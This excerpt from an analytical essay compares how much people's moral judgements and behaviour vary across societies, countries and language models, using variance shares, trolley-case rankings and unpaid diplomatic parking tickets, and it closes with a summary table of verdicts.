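Among the small-scale societies, differences between societies accounted for 57% of the lasting variation between people in the first set of stories and 19% in the second. Differences between countries accounted for about 8% to 11% in the European survey, but the survey figures include random variation in people's answers, which lowers the share that country can explain. Adding the random variation that the statistical model assumes for single answers reduces the shares for the stories to about 20% and 7%. The first set still shows more variation between groups than the survey does, but the second may not.

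Even that difference may have little to do with how similarity was measured. The European survey compared countries that share much of their history, while the other study included hunter-gatherers and residents of Los Angeles. Participants also judged the acts of people in the stories and didn't act themselves.

The most recent evidence on artificial agents comes from two 2026 studies, *Knowing But Not Doing* and the one by Russo and colleagues, which both found that language models' answers were more uniform than people's. Humans look like a loose cluster compared with these models, partly because the models resemble an agent that follows the majority.

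The table shows whether humans form a tight cluster under each yardstick and comparison class. The last column marks where actions or judgements appear to vary more than survey values.

| Yardstick | Comparison class | Verdict | More spread than survey values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices on which 80% of people agree | Coin tossers | Tight: people differ from each other 32% of the time and from coin tossers 50% | Not comparable |
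| Choices on which 80% of people agree | Agents that follow the majority | Loose: people differ from each other 32% of the time and from these agents 20% | Not comparable |
| Ranking of three trolley cases | Other countries | Tight: the same order in all 42 | **No** |
| Choice on the footbridge | Coin tossers | Loose: two people differ about half the time | Not comparable |
| Preferences in driverless car crashes | Other countries | Mixed: three clusters, which differ mainly in the strength of preferences | Unclear |
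| Judgements of intentional and accidental acts | Other societies | Loose: society explains 20% to 57% of the variation | **Yes**, but the societies were more diverse |
| Judgements of excuses for hitting someone | Other societies | Fairly tight: society explains 7% to 19% | Unclear |
| Returning a wallet | Other countries | Unclear: return rates fall with survey distance from the United States | Unclear |
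| Paying parking tickets without penalties | Diplomats from other countries | Loose: national averages from 0 to 249 unpaid tickets | **Probably**, though ticket counts have no upper limit |
| Schwartz's ten values | Other countries, mostly European | No distinct national clusters: country explains about 8% to 11% | Baseline |
| Attitudes to sexual morality | Other countries | Loose: overlap as low as 6% | A survey measure that varies more than values do |
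| Choice profiles in advice dilemmas | Language models | Loose: people vary far more than models | Unclear |
| Any set of actions | Other species | Unknown: too few shared situations | Unknown |
| Two-option choices | All possible policies, equally weighted | Tight if people agree clearly more than half the time | Not comparable |
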